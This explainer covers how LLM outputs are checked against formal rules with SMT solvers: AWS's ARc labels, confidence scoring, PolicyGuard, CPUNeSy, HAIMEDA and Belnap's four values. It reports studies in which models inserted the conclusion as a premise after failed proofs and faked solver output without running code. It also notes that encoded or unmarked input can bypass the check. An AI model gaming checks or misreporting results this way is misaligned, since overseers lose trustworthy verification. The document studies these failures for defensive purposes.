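Even a well-tested rule set produces wrong verdicts if it receives wrong facts. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with medical calculators. A language model extracted the values from each patient's notes, and ordinary code calculated the result. The code for all 55 calculators was right every time it received the right values. When DeepSeek extracted the values, 88 of 912 results were wrong, all because of extraction errors.

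A validator's translator has a harder task because it must identify which words state facts and which state conclusions, then match each fact or conclusion to one of possibly hundreds of variables.

### From words to variables

ARc's translator turns a question and answer into pairs, each with some premises and a claim. Bayless and colleagues give the example "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park." The first half becomes the premise `(>= totalAdmissionFund 50)`, and the second half becomes the claim `isEntryAllowed`. An answer that makes several points produces several pairs, and the solver checks each separately.

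Confusing premises with claims changes the verdict, because the solver takes the premises as given and tests only the claim. If the translator recorded "you have at least $50" as a claim, the solver would find no rules that prove it. Recording *isEntryAllowed* as a premise would be worse, because the claim that the visitor can enter would then follow from itself, and the validator would approve it unless the rules or the other premises contradicted it.

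Next, the translator has to find the right variable and value. Suppose an employee writes, "I've been working here for 2 years. Am I eligible for parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes. AWS compares two descriptions a company might give the variable *tenureMonths*. The first, "How long the employee has worked," has no unit, so a translator may record 2 or leave the variable out. The second defines the variable as the number of complete months of continuous employment and includes an instruction to convert years to months, with the example "2 years = 24 months," so the translator should record 24. The rule requires more than 12, so the choice of description can determine whether the answer passes.

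AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. It offers no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a company can use the descriptions to explain how its staff talk. AWS recommends including phrases people actually use, such as "working full hours" for *isFullTime*, and boundary cases, such as recording 0 months for new hires.

The type of variable also affects what the translator can express. If *customerType* must be either "veteran" or "teacher", the translator has to drop one fact about a veteran who teaches. AWS suggests a separate true-or-false variable for each. Where a fixed list makes sense, it should include "other" or "none" so the translator doesn't have to force a bad match.

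Even a good description of *tenureMonths* can't supply information the employee left out. The message about "2 years" doesn't mention full-time work, so a faithful translation leaves *isFullTime* without a value, and the rules don't settle the answer. If the translator fills in "true" anyway, an incomplete answer passes as valid. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that language models added similar assumptions to their translations, including survival obligations (duties that outlast a contract) with no basis in the source text.

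### Translating three times and comparing

ARc's main defence against bad translations is to have *k* language models translate the same text independently, normally three. It then gives each premise-claim pair a confidence score. For a pair with premises *P* and claim *C*, the score is:

confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" without contradicting *P*) / *k*

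Suppose the employee did mention full-time work, and the three models returned these translations:

| Model | Premises | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *isFullTime* = true, *tenureMonths* = 24 | *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true | 2/3 |
| B | *isFullTime* = true, *tenureMonths* = 24 | *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true | 2/3 |
| C | *isFullTime* = true, *tenureMonths* = 2 | *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true | 1/3 |

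To score model A's pair, the solver treats each translation as an if-then statement and tests whether it entails "if someone works full time and has 24 months' service, they are eligible". The translations from A and B do. Model C's statement is about someone with 2 months' service, so it could be true even if the employee with 24 months is ineligible. Two of the three translations support A's pair, so its confidence is 2/3. Only C's own translation supports C's pair, so its confidence is 1/3.

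The words "without contradicting *P*" exclude support that comes only from a contradiction. Suppose a model mistakenly returned two pairs with the same premises, one with the claim "eligible" and the other with "not eligible". Both statements can be true only if no employee meets the premises, so the translation would support every claim about such an employee, including opposite ones.

The formula tests entailment in one direction, so the models don't have to write identical translations. Suppose model C had recorded 24 months but left out full-time work. Its statement that anyone with 24 months' service is eligible would entail A's narrower one, so A's pair would score 3/3 and C's would score 1/3. AWS's documentation describes the score more simply, as the share of models whose translations are equivalent.

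A pair gets a definite verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which is 1 by default. In the worked example, neither reading reaches it, so ARc reports an ambiguity and returns the competing translations along with a situation in which they differ. Customers can set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1, but with three models the only possible scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore works the same as 1, and 0.5 the same as 2/3.

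At a threshold of 2/3, the validator would give a verdict on A's reading and report C's beside it as an ambiguity. In Bayless and colleagues' tests, requiring all three models to agree reduced false approvals but also approvals of correct answers. AWS advises customers who see too many ambiguities to improve their descriptions before lowering the threshold. Better descriptions would be the right remedy here, because stating the unit would prevent model C's mistake. The three translations also add time to each check, which takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

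LINC also translates each problem several times, but it takes a vote on the solver's results instead of comparing the translations. If one translation had 24 months and another had 240, the solver would return "valid" for both, and the vote would hide a mistake that ARc's comparison would reveal.

### When the models share a misreading

Comparing translations catches mistakes that the translations don't share. In the medical test, Li and colleagues also tried requiring two readings of each note to match. DeepSeek's wrong results fell from 88 to 35, and its right ones fell from 824 to 698. In the remaining 35 cases, both readings had given the same wrong result.

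Li and colleagues explain this by dividing errors into slips, which vary from one call to the next, and biases, which recur. Let β be the share of questions that invite a shared error. On those questions, each call gives the same wrong answer with probability at least 1 − σ, where σ is below 1/2. On all other questions, each call is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, where δ is above 0. If the calls are otherwise independent and the system follows the majority of *k* calls, the probability of a wrong answer, err(*k*), lies within these limits:

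β(1 − e^(−2*k*(1/2 − σ)²)) ≤ err(*k*) ≤ β + e^(−2*k*δ²)

As *k* grows, both exponential terms shrink towards zero and err(*k*) approaches β. If 3 questions in 100 tend to be misread in the same way, adding calls brings the error rate towards 3% but won't eliminate those errors. ARc's default is stricter than a majority vote. If each model made the shared mistake nine times in ten, all three would make it only 73% of the time, and ARc would report most of the other cases as ambiguous. ARc also uses different models, which probably share fewer biases than repeated calls to one model, though they still share some. Rhodes found that four models from three companies agreed on wrong labels.

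The effect depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues tested their full system, which requires two model calls to agree, on 240 questions about contract law. They compared it with the better of two simpler uses of the same model. The full system was more accurate with Kimi K3 and K2.6, no different with GLM, and 7.9 percentage points less accurate with both DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat the same error in both calls. A company could run this kind of comparison on its own questions before relying on agreement between calls.

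Models are most likely to share a misreading when the wording is misleading. Bayless and colleagues mention ambiguous pronouns and implied time periods as causes of wrong translations. For example, an employee might write, "I did two years full time before I cut my hours." All three models could record *isFullTime* = true, giving a score of 3/3, even though the employee no longer works full time.

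A translator that isn't a language model would be less likely to share such biases. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a parser with a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible meanings of a sentence. For instance, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. An SMT solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these meanings. FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it matches one, rejects it only if it has examined every possible reading and found no match, and otherwise abstains. Unlike a round-trip check, it doesn't reconstruct the sentence from the model's first translation.

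When Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof to filter translations for standard reasoning tests, every answer the system gave was correct. But those tests consist largely of short, regular sentences, which suit a grammar far better than a customer's message does. FOL-Proof's logic also has no arithmetic, so it can't check a condition such as "more than 12 months".

### PolicyGuard: narrow questions with evidence

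Another way to reduce translation errors is to give the language model less to translate. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) does this when checking contracts against a company's guidelines. Each rule has a list of true-or-false questions written in advance. A language model answers them from the relevant clauses and gives evidence for each answer. The SMT solver Z3 then combines the answers according to the rule's formula, so the language model never judges whether the contract complies.

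One rule flags non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that treat too much information as confidential. It uses five questions, slightly shortened here:

- L1: Does the definition of confidential information include written information?
- L2: Must written information carry a confidentiality label?
- L3: Does the definition include spoken information?
- L4: Must someone confirm spoken information in writing?
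- L5: Does the agreement waive labelling altogether?

The contract breaks the guideline if this formula is true:

`(or (and L1 (not L2)) (and L3 (not L4)) L5)`

Suppose an NDA covers both written and spoken information and requires labels on documents, but not written confirmation of conversations. Then L1, L2 and L3 are true, and L4 and L5 are false. The part of the formula about spoken information is therefore true, so PolicyGuard flags the contract. A lawyer who disagrees can look up the evidence for L3 and L4.

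Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines from one company and five of its NDAs, a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal team had verified the correct answers. With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, PolicyGuard's F1 for detecting violations averaged 73.7 out of 100. The best of four prompts that gave GPT-4.1 the guideline and the whole contract scored 42.9, mainly because the model raised so many false alarms. PolicyGuard made 97% of its decisions the same way in all ten runs.

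Some of this improvement came from clearer guidelines rather than the solver. Adding a more explicit version of each guideline to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, while PolicyGuard reached 93.4%. A better model also narrows the gap, and the newest models may well narrow it further. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 65.4 with the original guidelines, compared with 70.8 for PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

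PolicyGuard's narrow questions still need careful wording. One asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", so the model could answer no for a contract that required marking at some other time. The company's reviewers fixed this by editing that question, without changing the formula. Errors in the search for relevant clauses are harder to guard against. If the search misses the clause that requires marking, L2 comes back false and the system raises a false alarm.

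For a leave chatbot, a narrow question might be, "Does the employee state that they work full time? Quote the words." A model that had invented this fact would have nothing to quote, and ordinary code could check that any quotation appears in the message. PolicyGuard can work through every guideline for every contract, but a chatbot whose rule set has hundreds of variables can't ask about each one while a user waits, so it would first have to find the few relevant rules.

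### CPUNeSy: a certificate for each fact

Language models sometimes add the conclusion they are supposed to prove as a premise. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 translate reasoning problems into logic, then told it to prove the conclusions without changing the translations. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added a premise, and in over half of those cases the new premise was the conclusion. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. A validator therefore shouldn't send a claim back for retranslation just because it didn't follow from the rules.

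Software can detect added premises by comparing the two stages. Mistranslations are harder to find. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, missed the change. Letting the translator report the solver's result is also unsafe. *Know Your Limits* describes models giving answers that looked like a solver's output without running the code, at rates from 15.3% for a GPT model to 52.5% for a Qwen model.

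Li and colleagues' system, CPUNeSy, puts a gate between the language model and the solver. The gate lets the model propose only certain kinds of fact, excluding anything that a rule is supposed to conclude. In the leave example, the model could propose values for *isFullTime* and *tenureMonths* but not for *eligibleForParentalLeave*. The gate also checks each proposed fact against its source. If the fact passes, a record of the source and the check becomes its certificate.

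One of the contract-law questions shows how this works. Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a full contract within thirty days, and Chen then refuses without cause. The question is whether Zhou can claim damages. The model proposes four facts: there is a subscription form, it commits the two to a future contract, it identifies the parties and the subject, and Chen refused to conclude the contract. Two separate calls return the same four facts. Three rules then lead from them to the answer:

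1. The form counts as a preliminary contract.
2. Chen has failed in the duty to conclude the main one.
3. Zhou can therefore claim damages.

The model can't skip ahead by proposing that the form is a preliminary contract, because only a rule can establish that.

When the model could propose any fact, two calls agreed on a wrong answer in 9 of 235 cases. With the restricted list, none of 233 answers was wrong. In these runs, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues later enforced it in code with a gate that, by design, rejected all 120 conclusions they tried to insert as facts. Most of the accuracy came from the solver. With a single call and no gate, the system answered 98.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 97.1% for the two-call version and 87.9% for the better of the two approaches without a solver.

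The restricted list can't stop the model from proposing a false fact of a permitted kind. The source check is meant to catch such facts. Li and colleagues measured its effect separately on ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether an NDA supports a given statement. They kept the model's original readings fixed and had a language model recheck every fact that contributed to an answer. With DeepSeek, this withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement test, along with 51 right ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 right ones.

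After the recheck, about 11% of DeepSeek's answers were still wrong. The certificate shows that a checker accepted the fact, but a checker that is also a language model can repeat the original misreading. Li and colleagues calculate that the recheck is worthwhile for DeepSeek if a wrong answer is more than 1.81 times as bad as a refusal. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the models.

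### HAIMEDA: exact checks and similarity scores

Parts of an answer may not correspond to any variable. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, which checks such text without translating it into logic. The system helps an expert in Germany write damage reports on medical devices. A small language model drafts each chapter from the expert's information, and software compares the draft with that information.

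The software extracts dates, numbers and identifiers and requires them to match exactly, apart from differences in format. It accepts "03.11.2024" as a match for "2024-11-03" but rejects a serial number with one wrong character. For free text, it combines five similarity measures into one score, using some measures based on shared words and others based on embeddings. By default, two statements match if this score is above 45% and a second score, for how well the five measures agree, is above 40%.

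Sigloch and Benzmüller altered or removed parts of reports and ran 100 tests on each type of content:

| Type of content | Altered or invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The exact comparison still missed 17% of altered values, probably because it covers only values that the software's patterns recognise. Missing statements were the hardest to detect. The software can compare an invented sentence with the source, but it has to infer an omission from the lack of any good match. The paper gives no rate of false alarms, which makes the 45% threshold hard to judge. In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. Total time was 30% lower with HAIMEDA, although the final review took twice as long.

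Similarity scores, like word overlap, can miss a dropped "not", so they are a poor substitute for logic in checking a policy answer. They might help find parts of an answer that the translation left out. The exact checks are more clearly worth copying. Ordinary code could convert units and then look for each number from the conversation among the premises and claims. If the rules count in months, "2 years" should appear as 24, and the code would flag a 2.

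### Typical errors and how they show

*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors, which the solver's software usually reports, from errors of meaning. All the errors below are errors of meaning. The examples use the original rule, that full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible, and assume that all other facts are translated correctly.

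| Error | Example | How it shows in ARc |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | "20 weeks" becomes *tenureMonths* = 20 | A wrong "yes" passes. If "2 years" becomes 2, a right "yes" doesn't |
| Lost negation | "You are not eligible" becomes *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true | A wrong "no" passes |
| Wrong scope of a condition | In "You get leave, and a bonus if you work full time", the condition is attached to both | The claim about leave passes, with a premise that the employee never stated |
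| Misread pronoun | "My wife has been here three years and I joined in May. Can I take leave?" becomes *tenureMonths* = 36 | A wrong "yes" passes, unless the models disagree |
| Near-duplicate variables | Some models use *tenureMonths* and others *monthsOfService* | An ambiguity. If all of them use the one that no rule mentions, a right answer doesn't pass |
| Invented premise | "I've been working here for 2 years" also produces *isFullTime* = true | An incomplete answer passes |
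| Dropped claim | "You are eligible, at full pay", with no variable for pay | The eligibility claim passes, and nothing checks the claim about pay |

A dropped claim is easy to overlook because a "valid" result covers only what the translator could express. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of "a fake doctor's note". If the rule set has no variable for whether a note is fake, ARc may well find the claim valid. It also returns a list of the premises and claims it recognised but couldn't translate, which will probably include the fake note. AWS advises treating anything on that list as a warning, but the list omits any claim the translator didn't recognise.

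Companies tend to notice errors that block correct answers, because customers complain or ambiguities accumulate in the logs. An error that leads to a "valid" result is visible only in the recorded premises and claims, so a company needs to compare a sample of its approved answers with what people wrote. It can also have the chatbot repeat the premises in its reply, for example "Based on 36 months of full-time service, yes." The employee who joined in May would then see the mistake immediately.

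## Computing the verdict and reading the labels

Once the translator has produced its premises and claims, no language model takes part in the logical verdict. Two questions to the SMT solver settle it for each premise-claim pair:

1. Can the rules, the premises and the claim all be true together?
2. Can the rules, the premises and the negation of the claim all be true together?

For each question, the solver either finds a situation that fits (a value for every variable) or proves that none exists. The two yes-or-no results can combine in four ways, and ARc labels each one.

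### Four labels from two questions

The examples below use the original parental-leave rule and one more, `(>= tenureMonths 0)`, which rules out negative lengths of service. AWS warns against most rules without an "if" part but recommends them for excluding impossible values, such as a negative account balance.

| Premises | Chatbot's answer | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
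| Full time, 18 months | "Yes" | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full time, 18 months | "No" | No | Yes | Invalid |
| Full time, service not stated | "Yes" | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Full time, minus 3 months | "Yes" | No | No | Impossible |

With 18 months' service, the employee is eligible in the only situation that fits the rules and premises. The answer "yes" is therefore true in that situation, and no allowed situation makes it false. If the chatbot answers "no", the claim becomes *eligibleForParentalLeave* = false, which is false in that situation and can't be true in any other allowed one.

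If the employee doesn't mention their length of service, the solver can pick any value that the rules allow. It might return 18 months and an eligible employee for the first question, and 6 months and an ineligible one for the second, so the claim is possible but unproven.

A translator could turn "I start in three months" into a service of minus three months. The rule against negative service excludes every situation with that premise, whatever the claim is. Without that rule, the leave rule wouldn't restrict eligibility, because minus three is below 12, and the label would be "satisfiable".

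Two of the labels can confuse people who know some logic. In a textbook, an argument is invalid whenever its conclusion doesn't follow, which would include the case of the employee who left out their length of service. ARc calls a claim "invalid" only when the rules and premises prove it false. "Satisfiable" normally describes anything that can be true, including a claim that must be true. ARc uses it only for claims that the rules and premises neither prove nor disprove.

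An example in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* shows how easily the labels get mixed up. The policy is that employees with at least a year's service get parental leave, and a chatbot tells someone with three months' service that they qualify. AWS gives the label as "invalid", which is right if the rule means "only if". But if somebody encodes the policy as a plain "if" rule, as AWS does elsewhere, the label will be "satisfiable". A company that expects "invalid" in a test like this and gets "satisfiable" should check the rule before blaming the translator.

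### Why contradictions need their own label

If a validator checked only the second question, contradictory premises would prove anything, just as contradictory rules do. For example, no situation fits both the rules and a premise of minus three months' service, so the solver would find no counterexample to either "you are eligible" or "you are not eligible".

The same thing happens in a written proof. Suppose a statement A and its negation are both true, and let B be any statement. "A or B" is true because A is true. But the negation of A is also true, so B must be true. Logicians call this explosion. Also asking the first question detects it, because a claim that follows from consistent rules and premises can be true in at least one situation.

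The contradiction behind an "impossible" label may be in the user's message, in the rules, or between the two. AWS's example of contradictory premises is an employee who writes that they are full time "and also part time". If the rule set has only *isFullTime*, the translator would have to set it to both true and false. If it has separate variables for full-time and part-time work, the solver will find no contradiction unless a rule makes them mutually exclusive.

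ARc records each checked claim as a finding, which can also carry a logic warning. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckLogicWarning* defines this as a problem in the translated statements that exists regardless of the rules. Premises that directly contradict each other trigger the warning because they can never all be true. Minus three months doesn't trigger it, because it is a contradiction only under a rule. Statements that are always true also trigger the warning. If a chatbot replies, "You are either eligible or not eligible," the claim cannot be false, so it is labeled "valid" even though it gives the employee no information.

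### When the check itself fails

Three more labels report that the validator couldn't reach a logical verdict. They say nothing about whether the answer is right.

*Too complex* means that the input is more than the service can handle. Bayless and colleagues apply the label when the text, or its translation into logic, exceeds a length limit. AWS's documentation adds a time limit, which difficult arithmetic can also exceed. Its example is a single reply with hundreds of connected claims about leave, health insurance and pensions.

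*Translation ambiguous* means that too few translators agreed. If one read "2 years" as 24 months and another as 2, the finding might include a scenario in which a full-time employee with 24 months' service isn't eligible. That scenario contradicts the first reading of the chatbot's "yes" but not the second.

*No translations* means the translators couldn't express some or all of the text in the rule set's variables. A question about the weather gets only this label. If only part of an answer can't be translated, the label appears alongside the findings for the rest.

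ARc can also return no label because the check never ran. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, some ways of calling the service require the application to mark the text to check. If it doesn't, the request still succeeds without an error, and the only sign that the check didn't run is a usage count of zero. AWS also warns that the service may not evaluate a submission if any part of it is encoded, for example in Base64, which rewrites data as letters and digits. An application therefore shouldn't treat the absence of bad findings as approval.

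### Which label comes first

Several of the conditions can hold at once, so ARc tests them in a fixed order and uses the first that applies. Bayless and colleagues give this order:

| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the length limit |
| 2 | Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| 3 | No translations | The translators can't express the text in the rule set's variables |
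| 4 | Impossible | The rules contradict the premises |
| 5 | Invalid | The rules and premises entail the negation of the claim |
| 6 | Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim |
| 7 | Satisfiable | They entail neither |

The validator must test for "impossible" before "invalid" and "valid". If the rules contradict the premises, every statement follows from them (explosion), so the conditions for both of those labels are true. Once the validator has ruled out a contradiction, exactly one of the last three conditions holds, so it can test them in any order.

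### Combining several findings

An answer that makes several points gets several findings, but an application often needs one overall result. To produce it, AWS ranks the findings in a separate order, by severity, and takes the worst. In its sample code, "translation ambiguous" and "too complex" tie as the worst, followed by "impossible", "invalid", "satisfiable", "valid" and, as the mildest, "no translations".

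Suppose a chatbot writes, "You are eligible for leave, you don't need to submit a form, and you'll get full pay." The first claim follows from the rules, so its finding is "valid". The second contradicts them, so its finding is "invalid". The rule set has no variable for pay, so the finding for the third is "no translations". The invalid finding makes the whole answer invalid, which seems right because one wrong instruction is enough to cause trouble.

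If the chatbot leaves out the sentence about the form, the remaining findings are "valid" and "no translations". Because "no translations" ranks as milder than "valid", the overall result is "valid", even though nothing has checked the promise of full pay. This ranking is practical because most replies contain a greeting or other text that no rule covers, and a stricter ranking would hold back all of those replies. But it means that an application has to read the list of untranslated claims as well as the overall result.

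The top-ranked label can also hide other findings. If one claim is ambiguous and the rules contradict another, the overall result is "translation ambiguous". Software that reads only this label will detect the unclear wording but miss the proven error. It is better to read every finding and use the severity order only to decide which to handle first.

### The park-fee question in full

The park-fee question that misled two LLM judges shows how a wrong answer can end up with the label "satisfiable". A senior wants to visit in the low season with $35.40, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. Three translators agreed on the same reading, for a confidence of 3/3:

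```
Premises: (and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason
               (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))
Claim:    (not isEntryAllowed)
```

Neither the question nor the answer mentions credits, so the premises leave the number of credits open. Credits cost 60 cents per dollar of value, come in blocks of five and lower the senior discount from 40% to 25%. That leaves four possibilities:

| Credits used | Price after discount and fee | Spent on credits | Paid in cash | Total with tax |
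|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.50 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $38.125 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.7375 |
| 10 | $38.125 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.5375 |
| 15 | $38.125 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.3375 |

Credits may cover at most half the price, so twenty would be too many. Only the last row is within the budget. The judges assumed that using credits would make the visit more expensive, which is true for five or ten credits but false for fifteen. Someone who checked this by trying one small purchase would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

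The solver doesn't have to guess which rows to try. It found a situation for each of the two questions, and ARc returned both:

| Variable | Claim true, visitor can't enter | Claim false, visitor can enter |
|---|---|---|
| *creditUnit* (blocks of five credits) | 0 | 3 |
| *finalAdmissionFee* | $35.75 | $38.125 |
| *isEntryAllowed* | false | true |

The two fees aren't directly comparable, since $35.75 includes tax and $38.125 doesn't. In the second scenario, the solver takes the tax out of the budget, which leaves $32.18. After spending $9 on credits, the visitor has $23.18 in cash and $15 in credits. Together these are worth $38.18, about six cents more than the $38.125 fee.

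Since the claim can be true or false, the label is "satisfiable" and the answer doesn't pass. "Yes, $35.40 is enough" would get the same label, because the visitor can't enter without credits.

This result is slightly odd because the visitor asked whether they *can* visit, and most people would say that one affordable way to do it is enough for a "yes". The chatbot's "no" would then be wrong, and the natural label would be "invalid". But ARc treats the number of credits as a missing fact, like an unstated length of service, although it is the visitor's choice. ARc's logic has no quantifiers, which are expressions such as "there is some number of credits for which …". Bayless and colleagues left them out because policies written for people rarely need complicated ones.

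A "satisfiable" label can therefore mean that the user has to supply a fact or that the user has an option the answer overlooked. Someone has to check which variables differ between the two scenarios to tell which meaning applies. Here *creditUnit* differs, so the answer should mention credits. The answer "Yes, if you buy 15 credits" adds the missing condition as a premise, and the rules should then be enough to prove the claim.

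### Rules and scenarios as evidence

ARc returns different evidence with each logical label:

| Label | Rules returned | Scenarios returned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Supporting rules | One in which the claim is true |
| Invalid | Contradicting rules | None |
| Satisfiable | None | One in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |
| Impossible | Contradicting rules | None |

The lists of rules come from the solver's failed searches. When an SMT solver proves that a set of constraints can't all hold, it can usually report a smaller subset that already conflicts. For the employee with 18 months' service, the leave rule, the premises and "not eligible" can't all be true. If the chatbot said "yes", "not eligible" is the negation of its claim, so the leave rule supports the answer. If the chatbot said "no", "not eligible" is the claim itself, so the rule contradicts the answer. A satisfiable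 finding has no list because both searches succeeded.

In classical logic, adding rules never removes a conclusion, so a handful of supporting rules is a complete proof even if the rule set has a thousand others. Bayless and colleagues say this evidence is enough for someone to repeat the check with a separate theorem prover. The list of supporting rules needn't include every reason for the verdict. If two different rules each make an employee eligible, the solver may report only one, so a rule's absence from the list doesn't mean it has no effect.

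The scenario in a valid finding is much weaker evidence. It shows that the claim *can* be true, which also holds for a satisfiable claim. Unlike the supporting rules alone, it also shows that the rules and premises are consistent, so the proof doesn't rest on a contradiction from which any claim would follow.

The list of contradicting rules also needs some interpretation, because the rules on it may not be at fault. For a service length of minus three months, the list would contain the rule against negative service, which is correct, and the mistake is in the premise. For Ryanair's passenger who was denied boarding, the list contained two rules that conflicted with each other, and the passenger's account was fine. Both cases are labelled "impossible", so a person has to decide whether to correct the facts or the rules.

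### What "valid" leaves open

A valid finding proves that the translated claim follows from the rules and the translated premises, but not that the premises are true. An employee who has worked for 3 months but writes "18 months" gets a valid "yes". AWS says the service checks exactly what the application sends, including false statements and text written to manipulate the chatbot. AWS suggests using a separate filter against manipulation. The obvious remedy for false statements is to take important facts from the company's own records.

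The chatbot can introduce a false premise too. An application can mark which text came from the user and which from the chatbot, but the translator determines what counts as a premise. One of AWS's examples of a valid answer is "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months." The words after "since" become a premise, although they are part of the answer. An invented premise is most dangerous when the user has said nothing on the subject. If the employee never mentioned their length of service and the chatbot made up the 18 months, the solver will treat the invented figure as true and prove the claim from it. If the employee had said 8 months, and the translator recorded both numbers, the premises would contradict each other and the label would be "impossible".

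A valid finding also covers only what the translator could express, as with the student who had a fake doctor's note. Adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so a claim that follows without a missing premise would also follow with it. If the leave rule requires that the employee isn't on probation and the translator misses the words "I'm on probation", the solver can't prove "you are eligible" and the label is only "satisfiable". The fake note gets through because the rules accept a doctor's note but have no variable for whether it is genuine, so the translation leaves that out too.

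The exception is a missing premise that would have exposed a contradiction, such as when the Ryanair passenger doesn't say why the plane left without them. Missing claims, such as "at full pay", don't have this protection.

A claim can also be "valid" when the rules are wrong or unreasonable. In the low season, a park visitor too young for the senior discount pays $37.50, with no processing fee. With 15 credits, that comes to $34.65 including tax. A senior with 15 credits pays 69 cents more, because the 25% discount saves them $9.375 but adds a $10 processing fee. The park may let seniors decline the discount, or it may not have noticed the problem. The solver can prove only what follows from the rules, so "a senior with 15 credits pays more than a younger visitor" would be a valid claim under this policy even if the park never intended it.

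### Belnap's four values

The four logical labels closely match a scheme that the logician Nuel Belnap published in 1977 for computers that receive information from several sources. In Belnap's scheme, the computer may have been told that a statement is true, that it is false, neither, or both. In the same order, the label is valid when the rules and premises entail the claim, invalid when they entail its negation, satisfiable when they entail neither, and impossible when they entail both.

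Belnap's logic and the classical logic that ARc uses differ in how far a contradiction spreads. In Belnap's logic, "both" applies to a single statement, and the computer can still reason about everything else. Logics with this property are called paraconsistent. In classical logic, contradictory rules and premises entail every claim and its negation, so every claim becomes "both". If two rules conflict whatever the premises are, ARc labels every question "impossible", including questions about unrelated subjects in the same rule set.

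In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its information from an LLM judge. To check whether a simple statement is true, the reasoning program sends the judge two separate requests, one to verify the statement and one to refute it. It makes each request several times and takes the majority result, then stores both results so that they can't change during a proof.

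The judge could neither verify nor refute the statement that America was discovered in 1492, because people were there earlier but the date is right from a European point of view. If "true" and "false" had been the only options, it would have had to pick one.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions with proposed answers from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the proposed answers were right. They used six models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the two requests with a single true-or-false request. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, and cover the three larger models:

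| Test | Method | Macro-F1 | Share of questions with a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | One request | 0.633 | 100% |
| GPQA | Two requests | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| SimpleQA | One request | 0.657 | 100% |
| SimpleQA | Two requests | 0.736 | 58.4% |

The two methods weren't scored on the same questions. With two requests, the score leaves out the roughly 41% of questions on which the judge returned "both" or "neither", and these were probably harder than average. A single request might do just as well on the remaining 59%. The results support using disagreement between the two requests as a reason to abstain, but they don't show that the second request makes the judge more accurate on the questions it answers. The two-request method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long on GPQA.

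"Both" was much more common than "neither". The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the statements, and could do neither for about 11%. The rates depended heavily on the model. In one comparison on SimpleQA, OpenAI's models returned "both" for 59.0% of statements and "neither" for 0.1%, while Anthropic's returned "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. A "both" from an LLM judge may therefore depend more on the model than on the statement, whereas a "both" from a solver proves that the rules and premises conflict.

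The words "sound and complete" in the paper's title describe the reasoning program, which correctly handles whatever values it receives. They don't apply to the judge's assessments.

In an extended version of the paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) tried the program on a small database about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts. They had deliberately made some rules wrong, such as one that classed benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) as non-addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and sent each to GPT-4o to judge. It found 92 contradictions between the database and GPT-4o's judgments, including 25 about opioids that the database listed as non-addictive and 11 about beta-blockers that it listed as safe for people with asthma. A classical solver that accepted both the database and GPT-4o's refutations could have proved anything from them. The paraconsistent program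 marked the 92 statements and kept the rest usable.

The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all spent waiting for the language model. The errors were planted and medically obvious, so the experiment is stronger evidence that contradictions stay contained than that a judge would find the mistakes in a real database.

A company could use something similar while drafting its rules, so that a conflict in the refund section doesn't stop it from testing the baggage section. Splitting the rule set by subject, as AWS recommends, achieves much of this without a new logic. Once the rules are in use, "impossible" is probably the right verdict for a customer whose case falls under two conflicting rules, because nobody can give a reliable answer until someone resolves the conflict.

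### One label for missing and conflicting evidence

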